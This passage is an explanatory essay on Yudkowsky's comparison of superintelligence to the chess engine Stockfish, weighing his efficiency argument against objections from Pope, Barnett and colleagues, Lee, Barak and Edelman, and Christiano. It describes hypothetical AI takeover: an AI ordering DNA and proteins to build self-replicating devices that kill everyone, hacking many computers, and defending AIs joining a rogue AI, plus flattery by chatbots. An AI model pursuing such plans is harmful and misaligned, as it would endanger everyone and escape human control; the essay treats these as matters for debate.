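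Opponents can also exploit the way the odds version of Leela handles draws. It plays as though they were strong enough to score 50%, so it often accepts an early draw by repetition against weaker players it would probably have beaten. In the thread below Kaufman's report, an amateur named Pablo Restrepo posted games in which he started with an extra rook, closed the position and then mostly shuffled his king between two squares until the game was drawn. He drew five of his 14 games against Leela and lost the other nine.

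## How did Yudkowsky apply the idea to superintelligence, and what do critics answer?

Yudkowsky cares about chess engines because he expects people to face an opponent like Stockfish outside chess, with their lives at stake. He made the comparison at length in February 2023 on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, and an edited version appeared as *Full Transcript*. The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, wanted to know how a superintelligence would differ from an ordinary general intelligence. Because their listeners were mostly investors, he began with market prices.

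Yudkowsky said the efficient market hypothesis isn't true of every price. But he said even the most arrogant person, if their confidence roughly matches how often they are right, thinks it is true relative to them 99.99999% of the time, and claims to know better about only "one in a million prices". The two figures don't match, since 99.99999% leaves one exception in ten million, but this matters little because neither number comes from data.

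He chose a very high figure because, he reasoned, someone who could beat one price in ten would trade only those and double their money every day. That is an exaggeration, because the profit depends on how wrong the prices are, but the argument also works with a much smaller edge. Anyone who reliably gained 1% per trading day would turn $1,000 into about $12,000 in a year, which is far more than even the best funds earn.

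Turning to actions, he said that once Stockfish has shown you its move, you can't find a better one without asking a stronger engine. In his view, a superintelligence would have the same advantage over all of humanity "with respect to everything". Adams took this to mean that it would know every human move in advance. Yudkowsky replied that it would instead have good probabilities for what people might do and have worked out replies to their good moves.

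Later, Hoffman suggested that nobody can know what happens after such an AI arrives. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that he can't predict Stockfish's moves but can predict that it will win. He said that if everybody were still alive, the superintelligence would prefer some other state of the world, in which it had used the atoms of people and their farms for something else. In his view, supposing that people survive is therefore like supposing that Stockfish blundered and failed to win.

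In the online material for If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same rule to plans for fighting back. They expect that a real superintelligence, unlike the film villain Ultron, would notice any flaw that the audience notices. They answer the objection that GPT-4o only found its better suggestions on the internet by saying that Ultron, in that case, wasn't intelligent enough to try reading the internet. They think people make the screenwriters' mistake when they propose to outsmart an AI with a trick that even a human opponent would see coming.

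### The premises of the argument

The prediction that everyone dies needs more than efficiency. It has three premises:

1. Somebody builds an AI that is efficient relative to humanity in every domain.
2. The AI's goals are best served by an outcome in which people don't survive.
3. The AI has enough means to bring that outcome about.

Stockfish mainly supports the step from these premises to the conclusion. If you know what an agent wants and the position is winnable, you can predict the result without predicting the moves. Stockfish also partly supports the first premise, since it shows that a program can be efficient relative to nearly everyone in one domain. It doesn't support the second, because its programmers chose its goal and everybody knows it. It doesn't support the third either, because the rules of chess give both sides the same pieces.

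On Bankless, Yudkowsky described one way an AI might kill everyone. In his scenario, the AI emails instructions to laboratories that make DNA and proteins to order, then pays someone to mix the products when they arrive. The mixture produces molecular machinery, which builds bacteria-sized devices out of a diamond-like material. These devices multiply using air and sunlight, and a few days later everyone dies in the same second.

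Yudkowsky said that a smarter AI might think of a better plan, but that an AI that is efficient relative to humanity could at least think of this one, because he is part of humanity and he thought of it. He applies the definition correctly, but that doesn't show that the plan would work. If such devices are impossible, or would take decades to develop, an efficient AI can't use them any more than Yudkowsky can.

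### How can you predict the outcome without knowing the goal?

When Adams asked what an AI would want, Yudkowsky answered "darned if I know". This seems a serious problem for his comparison of the AI to Stockfish, since you can't predict a win if you don't know what counts as winning. He responds with a claim about nearly all goals. The AI needn't hate you, he says, because "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else". Similarly, if you played an expert at a board game whose rules you didn't know, you could still expect to lose your pieces if capturing pieces helps in almost every game.

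For this to work, the AI's goals must leave people out. Yudkowsky expects that they will, because nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen goal. He draws an analogy with natural selection, which favoured whatever spread people's genes, yet people had no idea what genes were until recently, and they now use condoms. They evolved a taste for honey, fruit and meat, then invented ice cream, which suits their taste buds better than anything in their ancestors' environment. Similarly, he offers the "wild guess" that an AI that learns to predict human text might end up liking things that resemble people but are easier to predict. He agrees that an AI as kind as people, or kinder, is possible, but says that nobody knows how to build one.

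Adams also asked why an AI wouldn't mostly ignore people, the way people ignore ants. Yudkowsky didn't address the comparison, but his remark about atoms suggests an answer. People ignore ants because they have no use for them, whereas he expects a superintelligence to have a use for all the matter it can reach.

Quintin Pope (2023) objected to the argument from evolution in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. He put the chance of doom at about 5% and wrote that we learn "roughly nothing" from evolution about how hard it is to align AI. He argued that evolution could change only the genome, which sets up how a brain learns, and that people then acquire most of their values during their lives, whereas AI training directly adjusts the network that does the thinking. In Pope's account, people learn to want more ice cream because eating it triggers a reward in the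 brain. The lesson he draws for AI is not to reward bad actions, which he admits isn't easy.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar objection and add evidence from existing models. Millions of people use these models every day in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of bad behaviour, including antisemitic outbursts from the chatbot Grok and excessive flattery from ChatGPT. Barnett and colleagues think these look like human faults, not signs of alien goals.

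Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies train chatbots to sound friendly, so friendly behaviour is weak evidence of a chatbot's goals. Barnett and colleagues object that you could explain away anyone's kindness this way. You could suspect, for example, that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. They are right that the reply makes the theory hard to test on current models. But a reader of their essay pointed out that an AI's goals needn't be alien to be dangerous, since one selfish human with superintelligence could also cause a disaster.

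Efficiency can't settle this dispute, because a superintelligence that wanted people to flourish would be just as efficient and just as hard for people to stop.

### Does an AI have to be efficient to be dangerous?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this question on Arbital in a discussion about corporations. Some people call corporations superintelligences and consider them an equal threat. Yudkowsky disagreed because outsiders can often see a corporation's mistakes. A company's share price may jump when it fires its chief executive, even though traders had known for years that the executive was doing badly. The traders could not profit from correcting the mistake, so it continued.

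Christiano accepted that corporations might not meet this definition of superintelligence but doubted that it mattered much. He argued that neither an AI's economic value nor the safety problem suddenly changes when the AI becomes better than people at everything. Many of the conclusions people draw about superintelligence follow from efficiency, he argued, but almost none of them require it. Yudkowsky conceded that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered". He still found it useful as a quick reply to people who say that a very capable AI would do something when they can think of a better option themselves.

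This concession weakens the comparison with Stockfish. The danger is more plausible under the weaker assumption, since an AI could kill everyone without being fully efficient. But the outcome is less certain, because the AI might have a blind spot, as KataGo did with rings of stones. You can no longer reject every plan to stop the AI by saying that it would have thought of that.

Pope made much the same objection to the Bankless definition, which he called "way too high a bar". He thought the first risky or transformative systems would probably still be worse than people at some tasks. His example was GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which beat most people on difficult exams but couldn't reliably count the words in a sentence.

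Models are far stronger now, so the example is out of date. But another of Pope's points suggests why abilities might stay uneven. A program can play any number of games of Go against itself and score each one by the rules, but nobody can generate and score scientific discoveries that way. Chess is like Go in this respect, so Stockfish comes from the kind of domain where AI is easiest to train.

Yudkowsky replied to Pope about another part of the interview but doesn't seem to have answered this objection. On Bankless, though, he said he expects the uneven stage to be short because once an AI can write the next AI, its lead will grow faster and faster. He predicted that superintelligence will kill everyone before weaker AIs have killed a million people. He also pointed to Go, where programs went from competing with professionals to beating the world champion in about a year. A year later,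 AlphaGo Zero learned the game without training on any human play.

Pope answered that progress on a single task is often sudden, while progress averaged over many tasks is much smoother. He wrote that DeepMind could probably train a program to sort lists better than any human in about a second, and that nobody would conclude from this that general intelligence will arrive suddenly.

Barnett and colleagues also expect a long middle period in which people can find problems and fix them. They compare AI in that period to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that enslaved dragons will roast you once they are mature, whether they grow up quickly or slowly. The analogy assumes that nothing people learn from young dragons helps with adult ones, which is the point in dispute.

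### Is the world enough like a chessboard?

Other critics accept that AI will become superhuman but doubt that this will let it win. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (Understanding AI, 2025), the journalist Timothy B. Lee points out that chess players can see the whole board and that the rules are simple enough for an engine to look many moves ahead. A general, by contrast, doesn't know the enemy's full position or everything that might go wrong.

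Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have replied to Lee, but his other model, market prices, partly answers the point. Share prices depend on wars, inventions and elections, and you still can't outguess them. A market only produces estimates, though. As Arbital acknowledges, nobody knows how to make a market design a nuclear power plant so well that no engineer could improve on it. So neither model is an example of efficient action in the wider world, since market prices don't act and Stockfish only plays chess.

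Uncertainty also limits the advantage that efficiency gives. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss better than anyone else, so you and a superintelligence are efficient relative to each other at this task, and neither has an advantage.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argued in detail that the advantage shrinks as plans cover longer periods. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one for the next few days, but its lead fades for later dates. They expect the same in business and politics, and conclude that an AI engineer would be more valuable than an AI chief executive. As evidence, they cite Swedish army tests in which the heads of large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors.

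The test scores are weak evidence because, as one commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay noted, companies also choose leaders for their experience and other abilities, which lowers the average score even if intelligence helps a great deal. In the essay's LessWrong discussion, Vanessa Kosoy challenged the comparison with chaotic systems. The effect of the starting point disappears over time in such systems, but she argued that this needn't happen when resources and technology can keep growing. One reply in defense of the essay was that simple models already predict the long-term trend well, and the rest is noise.

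Another commenter in that discussion tried to answer as Yudkowsky might. If long-term planning gives the AI no advantage, the commenter argued, it will instead choose short, simple plans that use its strengths, such as breaking into as many computers as possible. This follows from the definition of efficiency and is a good reply to the argument about planning, but it doesn't show that a short plan would be enough.

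Lee also argues that living things are so complex that even a superintelligence would have to run slow experiments to understand them, and would often get surprising results. Yudkowsky and Soares say that some products of evolution, like the peacock's tail, are impossible to predict however clever you are. But their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life.

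Yudkowsky has long believed that a superintelligence could learn a great deal from very little data. A reader of Understanding AI quoted his 2008 claim that one watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame, though it might not be the leading hypothesis. Lee's objection is about testing, which a theory still needs no matter how early a superintelligence thinks of it.

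Lee also argues that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. He notes that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped win the Second World War without gaining much political power. Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to argue that skill can make up for material. If Magnus Carlsen started a game against you without one of his rooks, you would probably still lose, and the greater the difference in skill, the more pieces he could give up. Leela's odds games support this, but people did much better when they had more time. Nobody knows how much intelligence it would take to make up for an army or a power grid.

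An AI might also get resources by persuading people to hand them over. Barak and Edelman are sceptical, and suggest trying to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion replied that people are better than other dogs at getting a bone from a dog, because they can distract it or offer it something it wants more.

### Could people ask their own AI for help?

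Lee says that if you run your own copy of Stockfish and play its moves, you have about an even chance against Stockfish. He therefore compares the best AI with people advised by the second-best AI. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, and rival companies to catch up within months. Barak and Edelman likewise think people could use AI with short-term goals to defend themselves, for example by making computer systems much harder to hack.

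Yudkowsky's definition allows for this, since he said you can't improve on Stockfish's move unless you consult a stronger AI. But when Adams asked on Bankless why people couldn't build good AIs to fight the bad ones, Yudkowsky answered that nobody knows how to build a good one. He expects the first very powerful AI to kill everyone before anybody learns how. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay, who thought a takeover less likely than not, worried that the defending AIs might join the other side if they also have the wrong goals.

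Chess offers some support for this worry. Teams of people and engines used to beat engines playing alone, but Barak and Edelman note that major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. If you play Stockfish's moves without understanding them, you rely entirely on those moves being aimed at winning. You can be sure of that in chess, but you would have to establish a superhuman adviser's goals before relying on it in the same way.
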